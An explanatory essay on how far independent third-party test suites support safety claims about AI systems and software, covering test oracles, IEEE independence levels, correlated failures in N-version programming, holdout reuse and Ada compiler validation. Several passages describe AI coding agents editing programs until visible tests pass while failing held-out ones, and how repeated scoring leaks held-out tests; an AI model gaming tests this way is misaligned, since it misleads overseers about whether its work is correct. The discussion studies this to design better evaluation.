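# Independent third-party test suites as evidence for safety claims about AI systems

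## What a test suite shows and what makes it independent

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Developers test their own programs, and outsiders such as standards bodies, customers, government laboratories and university researchers often test them too. AI systems go through both kinds of testing, and people cite the results as evidence that a system is safe. What outside tests add to the developer's own depends on what a passing test can show and on what people mean by "independent".

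*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains testing with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose a programmer knows the exception for centuries but misses the rule about 400. Her code returns "false" for the year 2000. She writes her tests from the same incomplete rule, so she also enters "false" as the right answer for 2000. Her tests for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 all pass, even though the program is wrong about 2000.

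This mistake has reached real products. On 29 February 2000, more than a thousand post office cash machines in Japan failed to start, and the weather agency's system misreported conditions around the country. Joyce (2000), in *Leap year bug stops computer systems across Japan*, attributed the failures to software that included the leap-year exception for century years but not the one for years divisible by 400. Joyce did not report how the systems were tested, so we don't know whether tests containing the same mistake hid it.

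In the leap-year case, the rule is the specification, the written description of what the program should do. A test pairs an input with an oracle, a way to check whether the output is right. The programmer's four tests are a visible suite because the developer (a company, a person or an AI coding agent) can run them while building the program. A held-out suite tests the program against the same specification, but the developer never sees those tests. If a colleague reads the rule to the end and writes a test for the year 2000 without showing it to the programmer, the program passes the visible suite and fails the held-out one.

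Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, turn that difference into a number, the evaluation gap:

Δ = Pr[P passes every test in V] − Pr[P passes every test in H]

P is a program that a given way of developing software produces, V is the visible suite, H is the held-out suite, and the probabilities are taken over a set of tasks. If an agent writes 100 programs, of which 95 pass their visible suites and 70 pass their held-out suites, the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap alone doesn't show whether the agent tuned its programs to the tests it could see, misread some specifications, or had only a thin visible suite. A gap of zero can also mislead, because a wrong program passes both suites if the colleague also stopped reading at the exception for centuries.

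### Where an oracle gets its authority

The programmer chose a good input, the year 2000, but her oracle, the means of judging the output, failed. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the "oracle problem". They treat an oracle D as a function that accepts or rejects a test run *a*, and compare it with an imaginary ground truth G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(*a*) implies G(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(*a*) implies D(*a*)).

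The oracle for 2000 has both faults, since it accepts the wrong answer and would reject the right one. An oracle with the second fault is called a false oracle. It fails a correct system because it requires something that the specification does not. Outsiders write false oracles too, and a developer who trusts one may break working code while trying to fix it.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in order to defend an oracle's verdict. It might be a specification, a second implementation, an earlier version of the program, a person's judgement, or the existing code. An oracle based on the existing code accepts whatever the program does today, so it catches later changes but misses any bug already there. A third party, meaning a tester who neither built the system nor answers to those who did, therefore adds little if the tests come from reading the developer's code. When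 a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, there may be nothing outside the model to support the verdict. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and found that just over half reached their verdicts without a specification. They rank sources by how well one can defend a verdict based on them, but did not measure how often each kind of oracle errs.

Barr and colleagues say that where no usable specification exists, the last resort is to have a person judge whether the software behaves correctly. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, or standard of correct behavior, because different engineers or users may expect different behavior.

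### Verification, validation and proof

A specification can be wrong. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, describes verification as "building the software correctly" and validation as solving the right problem. Suppose the programmer fixes her function and a historian runs it on English parish registers. For 1700 it returns "false", as the rule requires. But England still used the Julian calendar, in which 1700 had a 29 February. The program is verified but gives the historian the wrong answer, and no test derived from the rule can reveal the error.

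Sion and April give two conditions, taken from earlier work by Zave and Jackson, for a program to do what its user wanted. The program P must satisfy the specification S, and S, together with assumptions W about the world where the program runs, must guarantee the user's requirement R. Tests drawn from S provide evidence only about the first condition. Every test can pass even if S fails to capture R or the world does not match W.

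A machine-checked proof greatly strengthens the first condition. The author states a property in formal logic and writes an argument that the program has it, and software called a proof assistant checks every step. A theorem about the leap-year function covers every year, not just the four the programmer tried. But someone has to write the leap-year rule in logic, and an author who leaves out the clause about years divisible by 400 will get a valid proof of the wrong function. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can confirm that a proof establishes the stated proposition, but not that this is the proposition the author had in mind. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called "inc", for increment, that subtracts one. It is provably correct because its only specification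 is that it turns whole numbers into whole numbers.

Proofs also rest on assumptions, and the better projects publish theirs. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the proofs of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). The project assumes that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. Any of these assumptions could fail with the theorem still true. Much of the proof's value is that the list is short enough to inspect item by item.

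### Kinds of independence

Engineers faced the question of who should check critical software well before AI came into it. IEEE's Standard 1012 defines independent verification and validation by three properties. Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or first test the ones they share with the developer, so that a common tool does not mask an error. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's prior approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget, and so cannot starve an inconvenient inquiry. The 2004 edition grades five common arrangements:

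| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team reporting to the firm that runs the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | An outside organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
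| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, which covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.

The grades are open to dispute. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined the software of the Space Shuttle, is stricter about the modified form, because in that form the checkers take both direction and money from the same organisation as the developers. It also describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent, since it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle program. The office was not financially independent, because part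 of its money for this work came from the Shuttle program.

IEEE's three properties don't include whether the developer has seen the tests. Classical practice favours close exchange between checkers and developers. The National Academies committee thought this interaction was the greatest value of such checking, and it heard from the US Air Force that findings arrive later the further the checkers sit from the work. Close exchange is sensible when the developer uses each finding to understand a fault, but it is riskier when the developer is an AI agent that rewrites its code until every test it can see passes. In experiments such as SpecBench, agents have passed visible suites while failing held-out ones. Sion and April propose a compromise in which the checker keeps the test code but returns the failing input, the behaviour and the guarantee it violated, though that input is then no longer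 held out.

"Independent" can mean that somebody else wrote the tests, that the developer has not seen them, or that the evaluator is free to report unfavorable results. An evaluation can easily meet one of these conditions without the others. A standards body may publish a conformance suite, a set of tests derived from a specification and meant for every implementation of it. The vendor did not help write the suite and has no control over its authors, but can download it and run it every night until the product passes. A company's security team may keep its tests secret from the product team but still need a manager's permission to share its findings outside the company. A consultancy might write its own tests and keep them private, but work under a contract that lets the developer approve whatever it publishes.

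Tests written by a different party may also not be independent. If one AI agent writes the code and a second writes the tests after reading that code, the second is likely to adopt the first one's interpretation of the specification. Ghanem (2026) extends this concern to organisations in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, arguing that two firms can meet all three of IEEE's conditions and still miss the same faults because both use the same AI model.

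### AI models as test subjects

Much of this vocabulary suits programs like protocol implementations, which let computers exchange messages by published rules. These programs are convenient to test because the standard usually prescribes the response to a malformed message, and a program that receives the same message again in the same state should respond the same way.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because the software around it typically picks each next word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Sion and April ran each of their main tasks five times for this reason. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Ghanem cites work by Ullah and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming flipped its answer in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions flipped it in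 about one in four. GPT-4 is old, and current models may well be more consistent. Still, a single pass is only one sample, so a useful result is a rate reported with the number of attempts and the range of phrasings.

The leap-year rule can be specified in one sentence, but nobody has written an equivalent specification for "gives sound medical advice" or "does not help with serious crimes". A complete one would have to settle cases on which reasonable people disagree. Developers' guidelines settle some of these cases. For the rest, the oracle is the opinion of a human or machine grader. Mughal and Bilal note that telling a grading model to decide whether an answer is correct does not supply a specification, because the instruction does not describe the intended behaviour. An outside evaluator and a developer can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same answer without either having misread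 anything.

A score also depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. A model that can run code and retry for hours may finish tasks that it fails in a plain chat window. If the developer and the outside tester use different scaffolds, they are testing different systems, even though the model has the same name. Using the same scaffold avoids this, but any fault in it can affect both tests, which is the situation that IEEE's rule about shared tools addresses.

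### From test results to a safety claim

A testable safety claim specifies what the system will or will not do and in which circumstances, so it is clear what observation would show the claim to be false. "The system is safe" specifies neither, so no test result could contradict it. Sion and April give an example from a document-storage service. The requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. The testable version is that, for any two different users A and B, no request by A returns a document owned by B, whether by direct access, listing, search, pagination or export. They also list the evidence needed and note that the specification left open whether an administrator may read everything.

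A safety claim about an AI model might be that a named version, with a named scaffold, gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in fewer than one in 1,000 requests of a described kind, as judged by chemists using a written rubric. The wording is clumsy, and people could still dispute the rubric and the choice of requests, but the claim is specific enough that a tester could prove it wrong.

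Safety claims are hard to support because they are mostly about what will not happen. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the agency's framework for independent checks on its software, lists three separate questions: whether software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will refrain from what it is not supposed to do, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. A few tests can show that a feature works on ordinary inputs, but software can misbehave in endlessly many ways, and each test checks only one of them.

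Suppose a system has passed 300 of 300 tests, every oracle was right, the developer had never seen the tests, and the inputs were a random draw from real use. A system that fails on one request in 1,000 would still pass all 300 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, about 74 per cent. At a million requests a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily. Without those favourable assumptions the score supports less, since a program that had memorised the 300 answers would score the same. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* concludes that no finite suite can separate correct code from merely plausible code, and recommends proofs. That conclusion is logically correct, but proofs help less with AI models, because most of what people want from them has no formal specification to prove anything against. The 300 passes directly establish that this version, in this scaffold, produced outputs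 that this oracle accepted on these 300 inputs.

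## How much confidence a second test suite adds in theory

Although 300 passes cannot rule out rare failures, they do count heavily against frequent ones. A system that fails on a fraction p of requests passes n random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

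For 300 tests the bound is 1 per cent, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

Stricter claims require many more tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider a protection system that must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). For 99 per cent confidence, testers need 4,603 demands without a failure. If they see one failure, they need 6,635 successes.

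Under these assumptions, a second suite of 300 random tests, all passed, raises n to 600 and lowers the bound to 0.5 per cent, whether the developer or an outsider writes it.

But the bound holds only if every oracle is right and the tests are a random draw from real use. Few test writers build suites that way. They pick boundary values, old bugs and cases whose answers are easy to check. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* makes a similar calculation, with the caveat that the calculation does not describe all benchmarks. Hand-picked tests can find a known kind of bug faster than random ones, but they give no bound for inputs that nobody thought of. Suppose a chatbot passes 300 random tests in English, and a tenth of its users write in other languages. The 1 per cent bound covers only the English requests. The chatbot could fail on all the others, so the bound across all users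 is 10.9 per cent. An outsider who writes tests in the other languages adds evidence about those requests that further English tests cannot provide.

### What a second pass is worth

Suppose that 20 per cent of programs of some kind contain a fault, that the developer's suite misses 15 per cent of the faulty ones, and that it never rejects a correct one. An outsider's suite has the same two error rates. Here is what happens to 10,000 programs:

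| Stage | Faulty programs remaining | Correct programs | Chance that a remaining program is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| After passing the developer's suite | 300 | 8,000 | 3.6% |
| After also passing an independent suite | 45 | 8,000 | 0.56% |
| After also passing a suite that misses 80% of what the developer's suite missed | 240 | 8,000 | 2.9% |

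An independent second pass cuts the remaining doubt to about a sixth. With the overlapping suite, the doubt falls by only a fifth.

A customer cannot tell which of these cases applies from the outside suite's own record, because the overlapping suite can still miss just 15 per cent of faulty programs overall (12 per cent that the developer's suite also misses and 3 per cent that the developer's suite catches). Someone has to measure the overlap directly. For a builder and a checker, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which flaws escape both by the rate expected if the two erred independently. For the two suites, this ratio is 0.12 / (0.15 × 0.15), or about 5.3, compared with 1 if they were independent.

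The example also leaves out false oracles. Suppose the independent suite wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct programs. It then rejects 255 faulty programs and 400 correct ones out of the 8,300 that reach it, so most of its failure reports are false alarms. If the suite also overlaps with the developer's, it rejects only 60 faulty programs, and about seven in eight failure reports are false alarms. A pass still means nearly what it did before, but someone now has to investigate each failure before anyone acts on it.

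The example also assumes that each program gets one attempt at the developer's suite and is dropped if it fails, but an AI agent may keep editing a program until it passes. Suppose the 1,700 faulty programs that the developer's suite catches go back for repair, and half the repairs remove the fault while half only satisfy the tests. All 10,000 programs then pass, and 1,150 of them (11.5 per cent) are faulty. A held-out suite that misses 15 per cent of the faulty programs would reject about 980 of them and reduce the faulty share of those remaining to 1.9 per cent. The same suite rejected only 255 in the original example, so held-out tests are most useful when the developer has been working towards the visible ones.

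### Why separate authors fail together

The mathematics of overlapping mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program for a critical system and a computer takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the versions should not be expected to fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Engineers had hoped for independence because two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs would then fail together only once in a million.

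They imagine the whole population of programmers who might have taken the job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If a manager picks two programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs as they occur in use, and applying the definition of variance, gives

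P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose two programs, written separately, each fail half the time on 2 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. Each has an average failure rate of 1 per cent, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.01 per cent of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.5² × 2 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times higher. The rate is higher because the same inputs are difficult for both programs, so when one fails, the other has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

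The problem remains even when versions are reliable on average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of versions fail on even the most difficult inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17 versions. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty because hardly any had been measured, so the example shows how far off the independence formula can be, not how far off it usually is. The result is also an average over possible pairs, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

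The theory allows for better luck if the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, programs written by different methods may fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, if method B also fails half the time on 2 per cent of inputs, but on a different 2 per cent, the two programs never fail together.

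This is hard to achieve. If the two programs share even a fiftieth of their difficult inputs, they do no better than if they failed independently. If they share half, they fail together on 0.25 per cent of all inputs, 25 times the independent rate.

### From programs to test suites

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to finding faults. Here θ_A(i) is the chance that procedure A misses fault i, and the average is over faults instead of inputs. Applying the same procedure twice, with fresh random tests each time, is less effective than independence predicts unless all faults are equally hard to find. Faults that survive the first round tend to be the ones this procedure is bad at finding. Two different procedures can do better or worse than independence predicts, depending on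 the covariance between their chances of missing each fault.

They illustrated the model with an earlier experiment on railway signalling. Its organisers trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers each examined two programs, with eight planted faults per program. Some faults were far easier for one group. For example, 94 per cent of testers missed a fault that only 15 per cent of checkers missed, and 81 per cent of checkers missed another that only 28 per cent of testers missed. From these rates Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that would escape various pairs:

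| Who examines the program | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does better than independence predicts on program 2 and slightly worse on program 1. On both programs it beats both matched pairs, even though testers were the weaker group. The study used 16 planted faults and student subjects, so its percentages won't carry over to other work. The ordering is less likely to be an accident, because Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two procedures are equally effective when repeated, using each once is better than using either twice. If one procedure is much better than the other, repeating it may still be more effective.

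An outside suite helps to the extent that its author looks for different things than the first suite's author did. A second team that reads the same specification, thinks of the same boundary cases and uses the same tools is more like a second checker than a tester.

Using this model for real suites assumes that the two parties miss any given fault independently. This was plausible for the students, who worked separately. It becomes doubtful if the outsider starts from the developer's suite, or asks the developer what an ambiguous clause means and tests for that answer. Littlewood and colleagues also treat each use of a procedure as a random draw from the ways it might have gone, and assume that each failing input traces back to a single fault. The fault-finding model also does not include false oracles.

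Counting faults also differs from measuring safety. A suite can find many faults and barely improve reliability, because some faults cause trouble daily and others almost never. Littlewood and colleagues therefore weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and the same equations hold.

Adding a third-party test suite is safer in one respect than adding a version to an N-version system. N-version systems take a majority vote, and Eckhardt and Lee show that on inputs where more than half of all versions fail, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong. With test suites, a failure on either one is usually enough to reject the program. Under that rule, a second suite can produce more false alarms, but it can't let through a fault that the first would have caught.

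### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. (*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the general problem, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.) Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that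 had been through several million tests.

The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level required, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

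The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these errors.

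The experiment set off a long dispute. Its main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams from each other. The critics said that the students who wrote the experiment's programs had followed no such process, that the program was small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to their own study of six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed from those versions before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

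In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They said the UCLA team had published no failure rates that could be used to test independence. Knight and Leveson had also isolated their programmers, some of them by 3,000 miles, and every correlated failure involved versions from both universities. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its teams less room to differ. They also cited a NASA-led study, in which one of the critics had taken part, that examined 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and reached the same conclusion as theirs.

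The reply is convincing on whether the programs failed independently, because independence is a statistical claim and the critics offered no statistical test of it. It does not settle the size of the effect. Knight and Leveson said in the original paper that their result was conditional on this one application, and student programs of a few hundred lines may not represent industrial ones. Ghanem cites two 2026 experiments in which programs written by coding agents also failed together more often than independence predicts.

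In the experiment, three versions together failed far less often than one, but far more often than the multiplication rule predicts. According to figures in the reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. Based on the original paper's failure counts, the vote would have failed on about one if the versions had failed independently.

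Knight and Leveson studied programs, not test suites, but they thought the same problem would affect tests, because people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused versions to fail together. If that holds generally, an outside suite is weakest at finding the faults that the developer was most likely to make.

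### Arguments with two legs

A second suite can also protect against mistakes in interpreting the evidence. Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two "legs", each with its own evidence and assumptions. For example, one leg might be statistical testing, which assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the other might be a proof, which assumes that the formal specification captures what people need.

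Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate what the extra leg is worth. Let a be the doubt that would remain about the claim if the leg's assumptions were true, and p the chance that they are false. Counting the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 10 per cent, the doubt is 19 per cent and confidence is 81 per cent. More tests of the same kind reduce a but not p, so they cannot raise confidence above 90 per cent.

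Adding a second leg of equal strength replaces p with r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If the assumptions fail independently, r is 1 per cent and confidence rises to 89.1 per cent. If r is 5 per cent, confidence is 85.5 per cent. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, r is 10 per cent and confidence stays at 81 per cent, so the second leg adds nothing. This happens when two suites' authors misread the same clause, even if they work for different organisations.

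These figures are cautious, because Bloomfield and Littlewood count two sound legs as no better than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence with independent assumptions would be 97.2 per cent. Their best result under the cautious rules comes from combining different kinds of evidence. Testing alone gives 81 per cent, proof alone gives 90 per cent, and the two together give 98.1 per cent if their assumptions are independent. They doubt that assumptions are usually independent, because a team that has misjudged how people use a system has probably misunderstood other things about it too.

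Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of a testing leg and a proof leg. The model links the two through the specification, because an error there makes an error in the test oracle more likely. In an example they consider reasonably plausible, adding the second leg cuts the doubt to a third. They also found that an entirely favourable second leg can even reduce confidence.

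Two of their assumptions, both pessimistic, show how this can happen: any system passes the proof check if the specification is wrong, and any system passes the tests if the oracle is wrong. In an invented example of 1,000 systems, the specification is right for 900, of which 180 are perfect, 675 have small faults but are safe enough, and 45 are unsafe. For the other 100, both the specification and the oracle are wrong, and half of the systems are unsafe. The tests reject the 45 unsafe systems that have a sound oracle, leaving 955 systems, of which 50 (5.2 per cent) are unsafe. The proof check then rejects the 675 systems with small faults, leaving the 180 perfect systems and the 100 with a wrong specification. Of these 280 systems, 50 (17.9 per cent) are unsafe.

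The proof check was so strict that most good systems failed it, so a pass was a sign of a problem with the specification. Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The possibility is still a reason to ask how many good systems an outside suite would reject, and to look for a broken test oracle when a system passes a suite that almost no other system has passed.

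### Picking the best score and reusing the tests

Developers often build many variants of a system, run them all on one suite and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because luck helps determine which variant wins. Suppose each of 27 variants would pass 80 per cent of an endless supply of tests. On a suite of 400 tests, chance moves each score by a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will on average be about two standard errors above 80 per cent, or around 84 per cent, even though the winner is no better than the others. With 1,000 variants, the excess would be more than three standard errors.

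The excess is smaller if the variants resemble each other, because the choice of tests then raises or lowers all their scores together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves. The winner would again score about 80 per cent on a suite that was not used to select it. The same arithmetic applies when a company tries many variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best result.

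Selection does more damage when the result is simply pass or fail. A suite that misses 15 per cent of faulty programs looks fairly strict when it is used on one program. But if an agent submits 27 faulty programs and the suite's misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 99 per cent.

Keeping the tests secret does not fully prevent this, because the developer learns a little about them from every score it receives. Suppose a developer submits 100 sheets of random guesses to a held-out suite of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, without seeing the questions, and learns only each sheet's score. By luck, some sheets score slightly above half and some slightly below. The developer reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets, then takes a majority vote across all 100 sheets for each question. The combined sheet scores about 60 per cent on this suite and 50 per cent on any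 new one. The best single sheet would score only about 54 per cent on this suite. With 1,000 sheets, the combined score rises to about 79 per cent. Honest developers can do a weaker version of this by accident if they keep whatever changes raise the held-out score.

Dwork and colleagues analysed this problem in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). Standard statistical guarantees assume that an analyst chooses the questions before seeing any results from the held-out data, and they can fail if each question depends on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues therefore limit what the analyst learns from the held-out data. The analyst sees the result from the visible data unless it differs from the held-out result by more than a threshold, in which case the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. This lets the analyst ask many more questions, though still a limited number, before the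 held-out results become unreliable. A suite becomes unreliable much sooner if an outside tester reports exact scores after every attempt, and sooner still if the tester returns the failing inputs, as Sion and April suggest.

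## What conformance suites and interoperability tests have found

Vendors can practise on a conformance suite, but each verdict is based on a written standard that both vendors and testers can read and argue about.

### From a sentence in a standard to a verdict

ISO/IEC 9646 is an international standard for testing products against communications protocols. The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, uses it for most of its test specifications, according to ETSI's *Conformance Testing*. A rule from QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, can illustrate the method, although QUIC's developers have mainly tested in other ways. Under this rule, a sender must not use the same packet number twice under the same level of encryption, because the two sides use these numbers to work out which packets went missing.

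The vendor first fills in an implementation conformance statement, which lists the capabilities and options that a product implements (ETSI, 2018). The United Nations telecommunications agency publishes the requirements for these statements in a text identical to part 7 of ISO/IEC 9646 (ITU, 1995). For QUIC, the vendor might have to state whether the product is a client, a server or both, and whether it lets a connection move to a new network address. The answers determine which tests apply.

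A test writer turns a protocol rule into a test purpose, such as checking that a server never repeats a packet number while it resends lost data. The writer then develops the purpose into an abstract test case. In the definition that ETSI (1993) reproduces, this is a complete specification of the actions needed to achieve the purpose, and it should let the tester assign a clear verdict to any outcome. In this example, the tester would request a large file, discard some packets so that the server has to resend their contents, and record the number on every packet. If a number appears twice, the verdict is "fail". If the whole file arrives without a repeat, it is "pass". If the connection drops before the server has resent anything, it is "inconclusive".

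The laboratory then reports the verdict on each test and gives a reason for each test it did not run. A reader needs the conformance statement as well as the report, because a vendor that answers "no" to every optional feature faces fewer tests, and its perfect score covers less of the standard than that of a competitor that answers "yes" to some.

### Ada compilers and their certificates

The US Department of Defense sponsored the programming language Ada in the 1970s so that its projects could share one language. This would work only if every Ada compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) accepted the same language. The department therefore required defence projects to use "validated" compilers, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999). Independent laboratories tested the compilers, a single authority settled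 disputes about the tests, and buyers around the world accepted the certificates.

SofTech, a Massachusetts software company, wrote the test suite under a government contract. Its plan, *Ada Compiler Validation Capability* (1979), proposed judging the suite by how many ways validated compilers were later found to break the standard, and how much each one mattered. SofTech also planned to write a guide to consequences of the standard that a compiler writer might overlook, and to base the tests on it. It accepted that tests written without looking inside a compiler could not find every error, and it chose not to look for errors that seemed unlikely to arise or to do serious harm. The tests also did not measure the compiler's speed, the clarity of its error messages or the efficiency of the code it produced.

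The Federal Software Management Support Center tested SofTech's own Ada compiler and published the results in its *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1985). Of the suite's 2,162 tests, 258 did not apply to this compiler, and the testers withdrew another 56 because the tests themselves were wrong. The compiler passed the remaining 1,848. Many of the tests were deliberately illegal programs, so a compiler that accepted everything would have failed. On some combinations of machines, the testers ran only a sample of four to seven tests from each chapter of the suite.

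SofTech had written the suite that its own product then passed, so the evidence was independent only in that others ran the tests and ruled on them. The 56 withdrawn tests were 2.6 per cent of the suite, and at least 13 of them would have failed a correct compiler. Other faulty tests may have gone unnoticed. When a compiler failed a self-checking test, the testers checked whether the test was at fault, but a test that wrongly passed a bad compiler would not have prompted that check.

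Scalpone wrote on Usenet, an early discussion network, that he thought SofTech had developed its tests with the help of Ada/Ed, a compiler from New York University. He recalled someone at a conference asking whether, if the suite and Ada/Ed had been used to validate each other, every validated compiler would have to share their bugs. The story is hearsay, but the question is worth asking of any suite whose authors checked it against a single product.

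The certificates were narrow. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Ada Validation Certificate* (1997) for one company's compiler names the version (8.1.5), the computer it ran on and the operating system, and expires after nine months. The 1985 report disclaims any warranty that the compiler otherwise conforms to the standard. The Department of Defense handed the scheme to the private sector in 1998. ISO/IEC, which later wrote rules for it, says that a certificate means only that the process found no evidence of non-conformity.

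A perfect official score is also less impressive than it looks, because it doesn't show any failures that the vendor found and fixed beforehand. Under the 1999 rules, the vendor runs a copy of the suite adapted to its compiler, and the laboratory evaluates those results before it witnesses a run. Fixing the earlier failures may be the main benefit of the suite. A Usenet post about the GNAT compiler, *Re: Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, reported that validation had exposed some problems that weren't obvious, but said that use by thousands of people was probably worth more, if it came to a choice.

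### When two implementations agree

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, has relied less on official suites. It requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use before a specification can reach its highest grade. The standards are written in English, which is ambiguous. If two teams working only from the text produce programs that work together, the text is probably clear enough for a third team. A failure means that somebody made a mistake or the text needs work.

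Interoperability tests can't detect a misreading that both teams share. Suppose a standard says that a length field counts the whole message, including a four-byte header, and two teams both count only the part after the header. Their programs exchange messages without errors. A third team follows the standard, but its program fails with both of the others, and the team may well change it to match them even though it was the only correct one. The experiment by Knight and Leveson suggests that teams working independently make the same mistakes more often than one might expect.

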